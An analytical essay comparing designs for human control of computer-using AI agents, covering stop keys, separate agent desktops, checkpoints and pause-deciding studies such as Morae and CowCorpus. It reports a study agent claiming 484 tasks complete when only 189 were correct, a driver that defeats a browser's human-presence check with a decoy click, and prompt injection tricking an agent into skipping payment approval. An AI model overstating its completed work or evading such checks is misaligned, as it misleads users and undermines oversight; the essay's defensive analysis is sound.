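Even a user at the keyboard may press the stop key too late, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Xu measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds between capture and action. At that rate, a user who takes half a minute to notice a mistake and reach for the key lets through four or five clicks, or more if the model batches its actions. Most wrong clicks are easy to fix, but one of them might place the order. There is much less room for delay with an agent that runs commands, because a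 single command can delete hundreds of emails.

Yue's messages also show that she first asked the agent a question, as people naturally do when an agent behaves oddly, and told it to stop only a minute later. People may hesitate less if they can easily undo a stop, so the stop button should have a "Continue" button next to it. A short delay before deletions and payments would also give them more time. Neither measure helps a user who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

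### Short and sensitive tasks

Defenders of this view can reply that these drawbacks are small for the tasks where control matters most. Someone who asks an agent to change one setting will wait for the result anyway. When a task involves money or passwords, the user ought to be watching. OpenAI advises people to stay present for payments and for changes to accounts and security settings, and to cancel the task if Codex starts working in the wrong window. It also recommends giving Codex one app or one clear job at a time. A user who follows this advice loses the use of the computer for a few minutes and stays at the keyboard throughout.

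In the last step of the grocery order, the agent enters a new delivery address and pays, which takes perhaps two minutes. A stray keystroke from the user could change the house number, and a window that moves at the wrong moment could make the agent click the wrong button. Exclusive control prevents both, and a user who watches the agent type the address has a fair chance of pressing Esc in time.

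The reply doesn't work for long jobs, because hardly anyone will watch an agent compare prices for two hours. But an enforced stop doesn't require exclusive control. The same Esc key, handled by the same kind of program, can stop an agent that works in a background window. Designers can therefore provide the stop for every task and give the agent exclusive control only for the few minutes when a collision would cause serious problems.

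## Second view: the agent works in a space of its own

Turn-taking makes sense when the user and the agent share one pointer and one keyboard focus. People who hold the second view would rather give the agent its own, so that the user can keep working and enter the agent's space only to inspect its work or take over.

Supporters of this view object above all to losing the use of their device while an agent works. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *UFO²* that most agents work by "hijacking the real mouse and keyboard", which can lock the user out for minutes at a time. Much of that time is spent waiting for the model, which took about ten seconds to work out each step in tests of UFO², their agent for Windows. In *Inside macOS window internals*, Bonacci (2026) attributes the failure of many agent products since 2024 mostly to the computer having only one cursor and keyboard.

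A separate workspace is also more reliable than a rule against touching the mouse. Claude Code's exclusive mode depends on the user following such a rule, whereas an agent with its own pointer is unaffected if the user bumps the mouse.

### A second desktop on the same computer

Windows can run several sessions at once. A session is a signed-in desktop with its own windows, pointer and focus. UFO² puts the agent in a second one:

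1. UFO² uses Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for operating a distant computer, to connect the computer to itself. This "loopback" opens a second desktop inside a window, which Zhang and colleagues call picture-in-picture.
2. The agent starts the apps it needs there. They run under the user's identity, with the user's settings and credentials.
3. Windows keeps a separate queue of mouse and keyboard events for each session. The agent's clicks therefore stay on its own desktop, and an app that jumps to the front there doesn't take focus from the user's email.
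4. A small panel on the main desktop shows the agent's progress. From there the user can answer its questions or cancel the task without opening the second desktop.

The user can move, resize or minimise the window. To take over, they can presumably click into it, as with any remote desktop. The user and the agent would then be sharing a pointer again, so the agent should pause first.

Zhang and colleagues compare the window to a sandbox, a closed area where a program can't harm the rest of the system. The comparison holds for stray clicks but not for files. The apps run as the user, so a folder the agent deletes in the window is gone from the main desktop too.

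They also say that the window adds little overhead, but they don't measure it. Their evaluation covers success rates, numbers of steps and delays on 203 benchmark tasks. With its best model, UFO² completed 30.5% of the 154 tasks in one benchmark and 32.7% of the 49 in the other, but these rates don't show how well the window works. To test that, researchers would need people to work on the main desktop while the agent runs in the window. They could count how often people lost focus or typed in the wrong place, and time how long they took to step in.

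Microsoft has also built a second session into Windows, called the agent workspace. Each agent gets its own Windows account and desktop, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Suppose someone wants Copilot Actions, Microsoft's agent, to sort their holiday photos. An administrator first has to turn the feature on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. When Copilot needs the photos, Windows asks the user for consent. The user can also choose in advance to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

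The permission covers the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders together, so an agent that only needs photos can also read and change a tax return in Documents. Separate permissions would let the user share only the folders a task needs. The agent can also use any app installed for all users, unless someone restricts that access.

The separate account still has advantages over UFO²'s arrangement. The agent can't reach most of the user's other files. Microsoft also wants every action of an agent to be distinguishable from the user's, so if a photo disappears, the user should be able to check a log to see which of them deleted it. A separate account is less convenient, though, because a browser there presumably starts without the user's logins. Once the user has signed in to a shop in that browser, the shop again can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

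Windows treats the agent much like a second user. A user who shuts down the computer during a Copilot task may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC". Microsoft lists this as a known issue, but the warning is reasonable because shutting down could erase the agent's unsaved work. The company's article explains how to withdraw access to folders but not how to take over a task that is underway.

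In December 2025, the agent workspace was still a preview for Windows Insiders, people who test unreleased versions of Windows. Codex, by contrast, ran in the user's own session on Windows, so it still needed the foreground in May 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). Running it in a second session would avoid that limit.

### A second screen inside the phone

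While an agent works on a phone's real screen, the user can barely use the phone for anything else. Phone operating systems normally tie a running app to the physical display, according to *AOHP* (2026), which proposes building agent support into the operating system. A virtual display lets an app run without being tied to the physical one.

Gemini's virtual phone follows the same idea. While it fills the grocery cart, the user can write to a friend on the real screen. The steps for getting in are simple:

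1. The user taps "View progress" in the chat or in the task's notification. This opens the virtual phone, with the shop's app as Gemini has left it.
2. The user taps "Take control" and does the next steps by hand.
3. To end the task instead, the user taps "Stop task", which is also in the notification and doesn't require opening the virtual phone.

A button that changes who is in control is clearer than a window that either party can click in. For passwords and payment details, Google tells users to take control and type them into the app instead of the chat. (The pauses in which Gemini asks for this belong to the third view.)

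Gemini has its own screen and focus, but it uses the user's account with the shop, so anything it adds goes into the user's real cart. Google doesn't say what happens if the user opens the same app on the main screen while Gemini is working.

### Background windows on a Mac

On a Mac, the agent can work on the user's own desktop, in windows behind the one the user is in. OpenAI released this feature for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes several agents working at once, each clicking and typing with its own cursor. A reviewer reported that the apps stayed in the background while agents used them (MacStories, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*). Anthropic released a similar feature for Claude Code on the Mac in September (Hall, *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac*).

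macOS wasn't designed for a second pointer. After Codex came out, Bonacci spent several days finding out how to get the same effect, and released the result as a free tool called cua-driver. (OpenAI may do it differently.) Suppose the agent has to click "Add to cart" in a Chrome window that lies behind the user's email. Bonacci tried these methods:

| Method | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Send the click into the stream of events that the physical mouse uses | The click works, but the user's pointer jumps to the button. |
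| Send the click to Chrome alone | The pointer stays put, but Chrome ignores the click because it lacks details that a real mouse click carries. |
| Bring Chrome to the front, click, and switch back | The click works, but the email loses focus. |
| Tell Chrome it is the active app without raising its window, then click through SkyLight, an undocumented part of macOS that manages windows | The click works, and the pointer and the email stay as they were. |

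Even the last method needs a trick, because Chrome allows some actions, such as playing a video, only after a sign that a real person is there. The driver first sends a decoy click to a point just off the screen, and Chrome then accepts the real click as part of the same gesture. This is clever, but it defeats a check meant to tell people from software.

Typing is easier, because macOS can send keystrokes to one app and the app will accept them. Like the agent that Zhou, Li and colleagues built, the driver doesn't use mouse clicks in apps that have a usable accessibility tree.

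The separation is incomplete. Right-clicks inside web pages arrive as left-clicks. Blender, a 3D modelling program, and many games accept only input that appears to come from a physical mouse, so cua-driver has to bring them to the front, and the user's pointer jumps. The method also relies on functions that Apple hasn't documented and could change in any update.

Claude's background mode has exceptions as well. Anthropic says Claude "generally" waits if the user is typing. The first time in each session that a task needs the full screen, Claude asks for permission. After that, it can take over the display without asking again that session, so it would help if Claude also announced each later switch.

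The user can take over by bringing the agent's window forward and clicking in it, because it is an ordinary window on their own desktop. But unless the agent pauses, the user and the agent will both be working in that window.

Claude's background mode requires macOS 15 or later and a Pro, Max or Ultra subscription. Anthropic also offers computer use on Windows, but describes the background mode only for the Mac. Background modes may spread beyond the Mac, since the documentation for Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, lists ways to send input to background windows on Windows and Linux as well.

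### What the user and the agent still share

The designs all give the agent a pointer and focus of its own, or nearly so. They differ in how much else they separate:

| Design | Identity | Files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UFO²'s picture-in-picture | The user's | The user's |
| Windows agent workspace | A Windows account for each agent | Six of the user's folders, with permission, and any folder open to all accounts |
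| Gemini's virtual phone | The user's account in each app | Whatever the app itself stores |
| Background windows on a Mac | The user's | The user's, through the apps that the user has approved |

Giving the agent its own space does not prevent conflicts over a document that the user and the agent are both editing. Suppose the user is writing the introduction to a sales report in an online document, while the agent updates the figures further down from its own desktop. The agent takes a screenshot and prepares to double-click a number. The user then deletes a sentence in the introduction, the text below moves up a line, and the agent replaces the wrong number. Because the agent never disturbed the user's pointer or focus, the user has no reason to look for a mistake.

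If the report is a file on the computer, the program may lock it while the user has it open. The lock stops the agent from overwriting the user's work, but the agent may then save its changes in a copy, leaving the user with two versions of the report, each missing some of the changes.

Sharing an account with the agent can cause worse problems than a double order of milk, because the user and the agent can undo each other's work. While Gemini fills the cart on the phone, the user might open the shop's website on a laptop, find a dozen items they don't remember choosing, and empty the cart. Gemini may well then start again from the top of the list.

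Sharing one app is hardest on a Mac, where the agent usually works in the same running copy as the user. The agent might switch the calendar to next month to look up a date just as the user is about to drag an appointment. OpenAI promises only that Codex's agents work without interfering with what the user does "in other apps". It advises people who want to keep using their browser to have Codex use a different one, which works but requires new logins.

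A Mac also has just one clipboard. If the user copies a paragraph and the agent then copies a tracking number, the user will paste the tracking number.

An action in one app can also affect another. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. The company says there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's apps.

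The first view's lock would be useful here if it covered only the document or calendar the agent is changing, instead of the whole screen. An interface could mark anything the agent has open and, when the user opens it too, offer to pause the agent. The agent can't lock an account on a website, but the interface could still show a message such as "Gemini is filling this cart" where possible.

### Losing sight of the agent

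An agent that works in a minimised window or on a virtual display stays out of the user's way, but the user also no longer sees what it is doing. If it opens the wrong file, the user won't notice unless they think to look. The same mistake is hard to miss when the agent moves the real pointer.

Google says monitoring is the most important way for users to protect themselves while Gemini operates their apps. A user who follows that advice keeps the virtual phone open and watches it, so having the real screen free is of little benefit.

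One answer is to let the agent work out of sight and bring up a view when there is something to see. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a phone agent built on this idea. In preliminary studies, users preferred such a mixture to an agent that was always in front or always hidden, though the best kind of view depended on the task. AgentLens runs apps on a virtual display and chooses among three views to show the user during the task:

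- Full UI, the app's whole interface.
- Partial UI, only the part that matters.
- GenUI, an interface generated for the occasion.

For the grocery order, a partial view of the cart might be enough for the user to check the quantities. A generated view could show three kinds of eggs side by side for the user to choose from.

In a controlled study, 18 of 21 participants (85.7%) preferred AgentLens. It had the best usability score, 1.94 on a questionnaire that runs from 1 (best) to 7, and participants rated their intention to adopt it at 6.43 out of 7. The study was short, but these results make AgentLens a good pattern for designers to try. People can still overlook a mistake in a view they like.

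*Sidekick* (2026) has evidence that bears more directly on mistakes, from agents that operate computers. The prototype gives unobtrusive signals of the agent's state while it works in the background. When the user comes back, it summarises what the agent has done, using more than text. In a study with 30 participants, people multitasked better with Sidekick than with two systems that reported in text, one in a chat and one in an ambient display. Sidekick also gave them more help in following the agent's progress and tracing its errors. This suggests that some of the lost visibility can be recovered without asking people to watch all the time. (*Calm Agent* (2026) pairs a background browser with small task controls for much the same reason, an approach closer to the fourth view.)

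I would be especially careful with generated views. If the agent puts twelve cartons of milk in the cart but records only one, a view generated from that record will show one, while a picture of the actual cart will show twelve. Designers should use the app's real screen for anything the user has to check or approve, and keep generated views for choices and summaries.

When the agent decides what deserves the user's attention, it can leave out a mistake it hasn't recognised. A button like "View progress" should therefore be available throughout the task, even when the agent reports no problems.

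## Third view: the agent calls the user in when needed

People who hand a long task to an agent usually want to do something else in the meantime, so they can't watch every step. A stop button doesn't help with a mistake they haven't seen. Supporters of the third view therefore want the agent to pause on its own when a mistake would be costly, as with a payment, or when the choice is the user's, as when choosing among three equally cheap drinks.

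The hard part is pausing only when the user is needed. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, by Kahlon, Rom and colleagues, says roughly that a phone agent should engage the user when necessary and avoid unnecessary questions. An agent that asks too little can buy the wrong thing, while one that asks too much uses up the time it was meant to save, and users may start to click "OK" without reading. Designers can fix the stopping points in advance or let the agent judge when to stop.

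### Checkpoints in Chrome

A checkpoint is a step at which the agent must pause for approval or for the user to act. Auto browse, a feature of Chrome in which Gemini carries out tasks on websites, has a long list of them. Suppose someone asks it to book a restaurant table that requires a deposit. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the task goes like this:

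1. Gemini shows a plan. The user checks it and clicks "Start task".
2. Gemini works in a tab marked with an icon, while the user can work in other tabs.
3. When Gemini needs the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser and leads to the right tab.
4. The user clicks "Take over task" and pays the deposit.
5. The user clicks "Give back task" or "Resume" in the chat, and Gemini carries on.

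The user can also take over unprompted at any time, or end the task by clicking "Stop" or closing its tab. Gemini asks for different things at different steps:

| What Gemini asks for | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| A takeover | Completing a payment, accepting terms of service, creating an account |
| Confirmation | Starting a task, sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
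| Permission | Signing in with help from Google Password Manager |

Users can learn such a list, and developers can test whether the agent follows it. But the list is based on types of action, and actions of the same type can be trivial or serious. Submitting a form might mean searching a library catalogue or applying for a visa. Checkpoints also come late. If Gemini picks the wrong evening, the user's next chance to notice may be at the deposit step, so the request to take over should show the date and number of guests as well as the amount.

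The list is also less fixed than it looks, because Google writes only that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation and "may" ask for a takeover. To stop before a purchase, the software has to recognise which button completes it. Google adds that these safeguards aren't intended to replace monitoring, which weakens much of the case for relying on the agent to call the user in.

If nobody is there to answer, a checkpoint holds up the whole task. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can work in a remote browser that keeps running after the user closes their device. But Google says the task stops when a website asks for a sign-in, until the user takes over. A task started at bedtime may therefore be stuck at the first page until morning. Agents could reduce such delays by going through expected sign-ins before they start, while the user is still there.

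### How Morae decides to pause

Checkpoints for payments and messages don't cover choices that depend on the user's taste. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, looked at how agents handle these choices in a week-long field study. Four blind or low-vision people gave a browser agent 638 requests. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but had completed only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the rest, either the request lacked a detail, such as a travel date, or several options fitted the request and the agent picked one itself.

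According to follow-up interviews, the users were unaware of the other options in 95% of these situations. The interviews covered only three ambiguous tasks per person, so the figure is best read as "nearly always". Sighted users might have noticed more of the options, but only if they were watching the screen.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses for such choices. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water at Target, an American chain store:

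1. Morae first does whatever it must to see the real options. Here it sorts the drinks by price.
2. It writes itself questions about the request and the page, such as whether several products fit. It answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important".
3. If any answer is "yes", it checks whether it has recorded enough for the user to make an informed choice. If three flavours cost the same and it doesn't have their ratings, it collects them.
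4. It then pauses and shows the options in a form that works with a screen reader. If no answer was "yes", it carries on without asking.

If the agent asked the user before sorting, it would offer the wrong drinks. Versions of Morae that skipped this planning often paused too early.

A test used 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded at these only if it paused at exactly the right step, and at the others only if it finished without pausing. All figures in the table are percentages. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of the necessary pauses it made. Operator was OpenAI's browser agent at the time.

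| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to pause when the user's choice is unclear | 18.0 | 33.1 | 60.0 | 18.6 |
| Questions at every step, without planning | 41.1 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 57.9 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8 | 55.5 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| Morae | 65.6 | 44.8 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Morae missed three in ten of the necessary pauses, and four in ten of the pauses it made were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. It did much better than Operator on tasks that needed a pause and clearly worse on tasks that didn't. On these figures, Morae does better overall only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, 182 of the 484 tasks that the agent reported as complete, or 38%, needed one. An agent like this is therefore most useful for shopping and booking, where the user often has choices to make.

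Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI, which Peng and colleagues had developed into Morae. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae (4.0, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with TaxyAI). Asking made Morae slower, at an average of 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI.

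All ten participants preferred Morae, though not only because of its pauses. Morae also plays sounds as it clicks and types, while Operator shows its remote browser as images, which screen readers can't read. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses, which would be easy to add.

### How VeriOS and ReInAgent decide

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, take a different approach. Their agent sorts every screen into one of five types before it acts:

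- a normal screen
- something wrong with the device or app, such as a pop-up or a lost connection
- a sensitive action, such as sharing the user's location
- missing information in the request
- several options that fit the request.

The agent acts alone on a normal screen and asks the user a question on any other kind. Once the user answers, the agent must act without asking again at that step. This rule prevents a string of questions, but it also means the agent may have to act on an answer it didn't understand.

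In tests on single screens, the agent chose the correct action 73.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the best of 13 other models. The 73.8% looks too high, because the other models' totals are averages over the five types, weighted by the number of screens, and the same calculation for this agent gives 70.4%, which is still a large lead. The agent did worst when several options fitted the request, choosing correctly 48% of the time.

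Recognising the type of screen is the crucial step. Existing models correctly identified 47 to 61% of screens. Two versions of the new agent, tested before the last stage of training, correctly identified 80% and 75%.

That may not be enough for everyday use. About six in ten screens in the benchmark call for a question, which is surely far more than in normal use. Suppose only 5 screens in 100 do, and the agent misjudges one in five of either kind. It would then ask at 4 of the 5 screens that call for a question and at 19 of the 95 that don't, so 19 of its 23 questions would be unnecessary.

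Jia, He and colleagues (2025), in *ReInAgent*, have their phone agent keep a written list of the details that a task requires. Suppose the user wants a taro milk tea for no more than 15 yuan:

1. Before it starts, the agent lists details such as the drink, the price limit and the address, and asks for any that are missing.
2. If the app offers a choice of sizes, the agent adds the size to the list and asks about it.
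3. If the tea costs more than 15 yuan, the agent points out the conflict and asks for a new limit or a different drink.
4. After each action, the agent compares the screen with the list.

ReInAgent completed 74 of 90 tasks (82%), while Mobile-Agent-v2, which works without asking the user, completed 57%. Both received information about the apps beforehand. Jia and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with missing or conflicting details, so the result mainly shows that an agent should be able to ask at all. ReInAgent noticed only 32 of 41 conflicts, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss them on crowded screens. It also sorts every request into one of the four kinds they tested (flights, hotels, takeaway food and shopping).

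A list like this has an advantage over the questions Morae generates for itself, because the interface can show the list to the user. A user who sees "price limit: 50 yuan" can correct the limit before the agent reaches the shop.

### When people want to be asked

A study from Apple asked people what they would want from such an agent. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, began by reviewing nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025. They sorted the design questions that these raised into a draft taxonomy and showed it to eight practitioners, all designers, engineers or researchers in user experience or AI. After revisions, it had 21 subcategories in four categories:

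- **User query:** how people phrase requests, what the agent knows about them, and what it does when a request is ambiguous.
- **Explainability:** what the agent shows of its actions, reasoning, plans and progress.
- **User control:** how people can step in, approve high-impact steps, change the plan and deal with errors.
- **Mental model:** what people understand about the agent's abilities, reach and risks.

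The taxonomy is a checklist and doesn't recommend particular designs, but it puts ambiguous requests and high-impact steps in different categories. An interface should also handle them differently. It should ask the user for a yes or no before a high-impact step such as a payment, and offer a set of options when a request is ambiguous.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the taxonomy with 20 people. Each typed requests into a chat window, watched an "agent" carry them out on a website, and could press a button to interrupt it. The agent was really a researcher in another room, moving the mouse and typing, but participants learned this only at the end.

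Half of them booked holiday homes on Airbnb and half shopped on Apple's website. Some tasks went smoothly and others were designed to go wrong. One request was for a trip to "Springfield", a name that many American towns share. In another task, the agent got stuck in a loop looking for a yellow iPad mini, which didn't exist. It also chose the wrong dates or the wrong warranty without any sign of trouble. Towards the end, it reached a payment on Airbnb or opened a customer service chat on Apple's site.

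Participants wanted the agent to ask in these situations:

- **The step is irreversible.** One person wanted a question before any purchase that they couldn't cancel.
- **Another person is involved.** The prospect of the agent starting a call with customer service alarmed one participant, who expected it to ask whether this was a good time.
- **The options differ a lot.** If the agent picks one of two quite different products, the user may never learn about the other.
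- **The site is unfamiliar.** One participant wanted to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though little was at stake.

They saw little point in the agent asking or reporting about steps that had only one sensible outcome, such as clicking the only button on a page. One wanted to hear nothing until the last click of a purchase, with the login and payment details already filled in. Another expected people to stop minding small automatic payments, such as for a pizza, once the agent had got a few right. Several would let the agent guess when a wrong guess would do little harm.

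These preferences suggest that an agent should decide whether to ask based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the user could undo it. Some participants would also have it consider whether the user is paying attention. If the user is there, the agent could quickly check minor decisions with them; otherwise, it could make those decisions itself and report them later. For risky steps, these participants wanted the agent to return control to the user, even if that meant waiting.

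People who are still exploring may not want to hand over the task. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, criticise systems such as Morae because the agent does the work by default and involves the user only at points the system has identified. In their chatbot for booking cinema tickets, the user makes every choice, and the chatbot remembers what the user has asked for and filters, sorts or highlights the options to match. In an experiment with 33 people, the final bookings left fewer firm requirements unmet than with an ordinary chatbot, but people were neither faster nor significantly more successful. This approach makes much more sense for choosing a film than for buying the weekly milk and eggs.

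Apple's study is limited because all 20 participants worked at one large technology company and already knew something about such agents. It also relied on what people said in a single session with a simulated agent, which doesn't have a real agent's delays. Someone who asks for a confirmation before every purchase may feel differently after dozens of them.

### What people do: 400 recorded tasks

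For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, CowCorpus, by recording 20 people as they each completed 20 web tasks with an agent called CowPilot. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. The participants chose the other ten, more than half of which were searches for information. CowPilot, which runs on GPT-4o, highlights each action on the page before carrying it out, and the user can pause it or take over at any point.

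Participants stepped in for three main reasons:

- **The agent was wrong or stuck.** In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- **The agent went against the user's wishes.** Sometimes it ignored a condition, such as shoes under $100. At other times the user hadn't stated one, and only thought of a brand of toothpaste when the agent picked a different one.
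- **The page was too hard for the agent, or the user didn't trust it there.** Drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs caused trouble, and some users took over early because an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

Morae and ReInAgent are designed to detect when the agent needs a preference the user hasn't given. Asking the user a question is less useful when the agent is stuck, because the user would rather have an agent that works.

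The paper's figures for the amount of user involvement don't agree. It states totals for the whole dataset and also average numbers of steps per task. With 200 tasks of each type, the averages imply these totals:

| | Stated total | Total implied by the averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's steps | 2,748 | 200 × 7.1 + 200 × 6.1 = 2,640 |
| User's steps | 1,476 | 200 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.9 = 500 |

The agent's totals are close, but the user's differ by a factor of three. Users did either 35% or 16% of the steps, depending on which figures are right. Rounding can't explain a gap this large, so neither percentage is safe to quote until someone recounts the steps.

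### Four measures and four styles

Guo and colleagues describe each user with four measures. They count an intervention as an unbroken run of steps by the user, so only takeovers count, and a pause in which the user just looks does not. Take a task of ten steps in which the user does steps 4, 5, 9 and 10 and the agent does the other six:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
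| Frequency | Number of interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | User's steps divided by agent's steps | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Position | Average position of the user's steps, as a fraction of the task's length | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.7 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The handback rate is one half because the agent acts again after step 5 but not after step 10. For a real user, the rate covers all of their tasks together. It can mislead, because a user who makes the final click of a task has nothing left to hand back. It also doesn't show whether the agent resumed the task correctly.

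An algorithm then sorted the 20 users into four groups by these measures:

- **Hands-off** users rarely stepped in.
- **Takeover** users stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often, did a lot of the work and gave control back some of the time.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently gave control back.

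The groups are plausible, and they suggest different defaults. A Takeover user might like a summary of what remains to be done, while a Collaborative user needs a quick way to hand the task back. But the k-means algorithm divides people into however many groups the researchers specify, so it would have found four among any 20 people. The participants were all between 20 and 30 and familiar with AI agents. They had up to three attempts at a task and chose which one to submit, so the recordings probably leave out some of the worst failures. A product shouldn't assign anyone a style on this evidence, but it could offer the styles as settings.

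### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user is about to step in, so that the agent could ask first. At each step, the model receives the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and it outputs either "ask" or "continue". They left the Hands-off users out of this part because those users had no interventions to learn from. Users had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data.

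The table shows the main results. The numbers of questions and of interventions caught follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Questions asked | Interventions caught (of 37) | Accuracy | Timing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
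| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | about 221 | 34 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The paper's headline result is an accuracy gain of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, but a model that never asks also gets 85.3%, since users let most steps pass. Before training, Gemma asked at nearly every step and so caught nearly every intervention. Training mostly taught it to ask less often, and it now misses 29 of 37 interventions. It also became more selective, with half of its questions now coming at the right step, compared with about one in six or seven before. That trade is worthwhile for some purposes, but not where a missed question means a lost deposit.

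The timing score is meant to reward questions that come at the right moment. For each intervention, the formula is

score = σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value of c is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step, and 0 if it doesn't. Each d is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. If false alarms came one and three steps early, the score is σ(1 − 0.2 × (1 + 9)) / σ(1) = σ(−1) / σ(1) ≈ 0.37.

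The squared distance is an odd choice. A false alarm one step early lowers a perfect score only to 0.94, but one ten steps early lowers it almost to zero, even though a needless question annoys the user about as much at the start of a task as in the middle.

The formula also doesn't match the table. A model that never asks has c = 0 and no false alarms, which gives σ(0) / σ(1) ≈ 0.68. This would be the best score, but the table lists 0. The published scores must follow an additional rule, perhaps that a missed intervention counts as zero. Gemma's lead over Claude, 0.303 to 0.293, shouldn't carry much weight anyway, because the test contained only 37 interventions.

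Guo and colleagues also trained separate versions of a smaller model for three of the styles. Each group of users was generally served best by the version trained for its own style. But the Hands-on version worked better for the Takeover group, probably because the Takeover data contained only 11 steps where a user intervened.

### The live test

Guo and colleagues then used their predictions in PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks the user only when the model predicts they will step in. They invited the original 20 participants back, and four came. Each got the model for their own style and completed another 20 tasks. Because four was a small sample, 12 new participants went through the same procedure.

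The 16 people rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated CowPilot, across six questions on topics such as effort, control and speed. Their average rating for whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent was 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot.

The result is encouraging but weak. No group used the old version at the same time for comparison, and the newcomers had never used it. The four who came back may have been the ones who liked it best. A statistical test found no clear difference between the four and the 12, but with groups this small it could easily have missed one. The ratings also don't show whether PlowPilot asked at the right moments, since people might simply have liked getting fewer requests for confirmation.

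A better test would randomly assign people to three versions: one that asks at every step, one that asks at random moments and one that follows the model. The last two would ask equally often. The test would measure wrong orders as well as ratings. It would also have to handle new users, whose style nobody knows yet.

### When the agent doesn't know it should ask

An agent that has misread the situation won't see any reason to ask the user. When the simulated agent in Apple's study chose the wrong warranty, it appeared to be working normally. A real agent that thought it had chosen correctly would carry on in the same way.

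*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) names prompt injection through web pages and other outside content as the main new threat to browsers with agents. If hidden instructions mislead the agent into treating a payment as already approved, it may not ask the user. The program surrounding the model should therefore require the user's approval for payments, messages and deletions, regardless of the model's output. This ensures that the user is asked, though they may still approve a manipulated order by mistake.

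The models in CowCorpus also learn from users' oversights, so they predict when users will step in, which isn't always when they should. If a user didn't notice that the agent had picked one of three equally cheap drinks, that step is recorded as one where the agent was right to continue. The blind and low-vision users in Morae's field study missed nearly all such choices. A model trained on their interventions would learn to continue at the steps where Morae pauses. The Hands-off users, whom the training left out, might need well-placed questions more than anyone, since they catch so little themselves.

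Morae's test used a better standard. Two annotators reviewed the recordings and marked the steps where the agent had needed the user's input, whether or not the user had noticed. Researchers could do the same with CowCorpus, and could also ask users to review their own recordings and say where they would have wanted the agent to ask them a question.

Supporters of the third view can fairly reply that the agent doesn't have to catch everything. Morae made seven in ten of the necessary pauses, far more than its users would have caught on their own. When the user is choosing between products, a missed pause usually leads to a minor mistake, such as buying the wrong flavour of water, so an agent that asks most of the time is a clear improvement. But missing three pauses in ten would be unacceptable for payments or deletions. Designers can let the model decide when to ask about preferences, but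 they should use fixed, enforced checkpoints for anything the user can't undo.

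## Fourth view: the user sets limits and checks when it suits

Under the third view, the user still has to be available when the agent asks. Supporters of the fourth view want the user to decide beforehand what the agent may do, then check on, change or stop the task at any time. For the grocery order, the user might allow only one shop, set a $60 limit and forbid substitutes for the eggs. The agent could then fill the cart overnight, and the user could check it at breakfast.

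The case for this view gets stronger the longer agents work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, so most users weren't leaving the agent alone for long.

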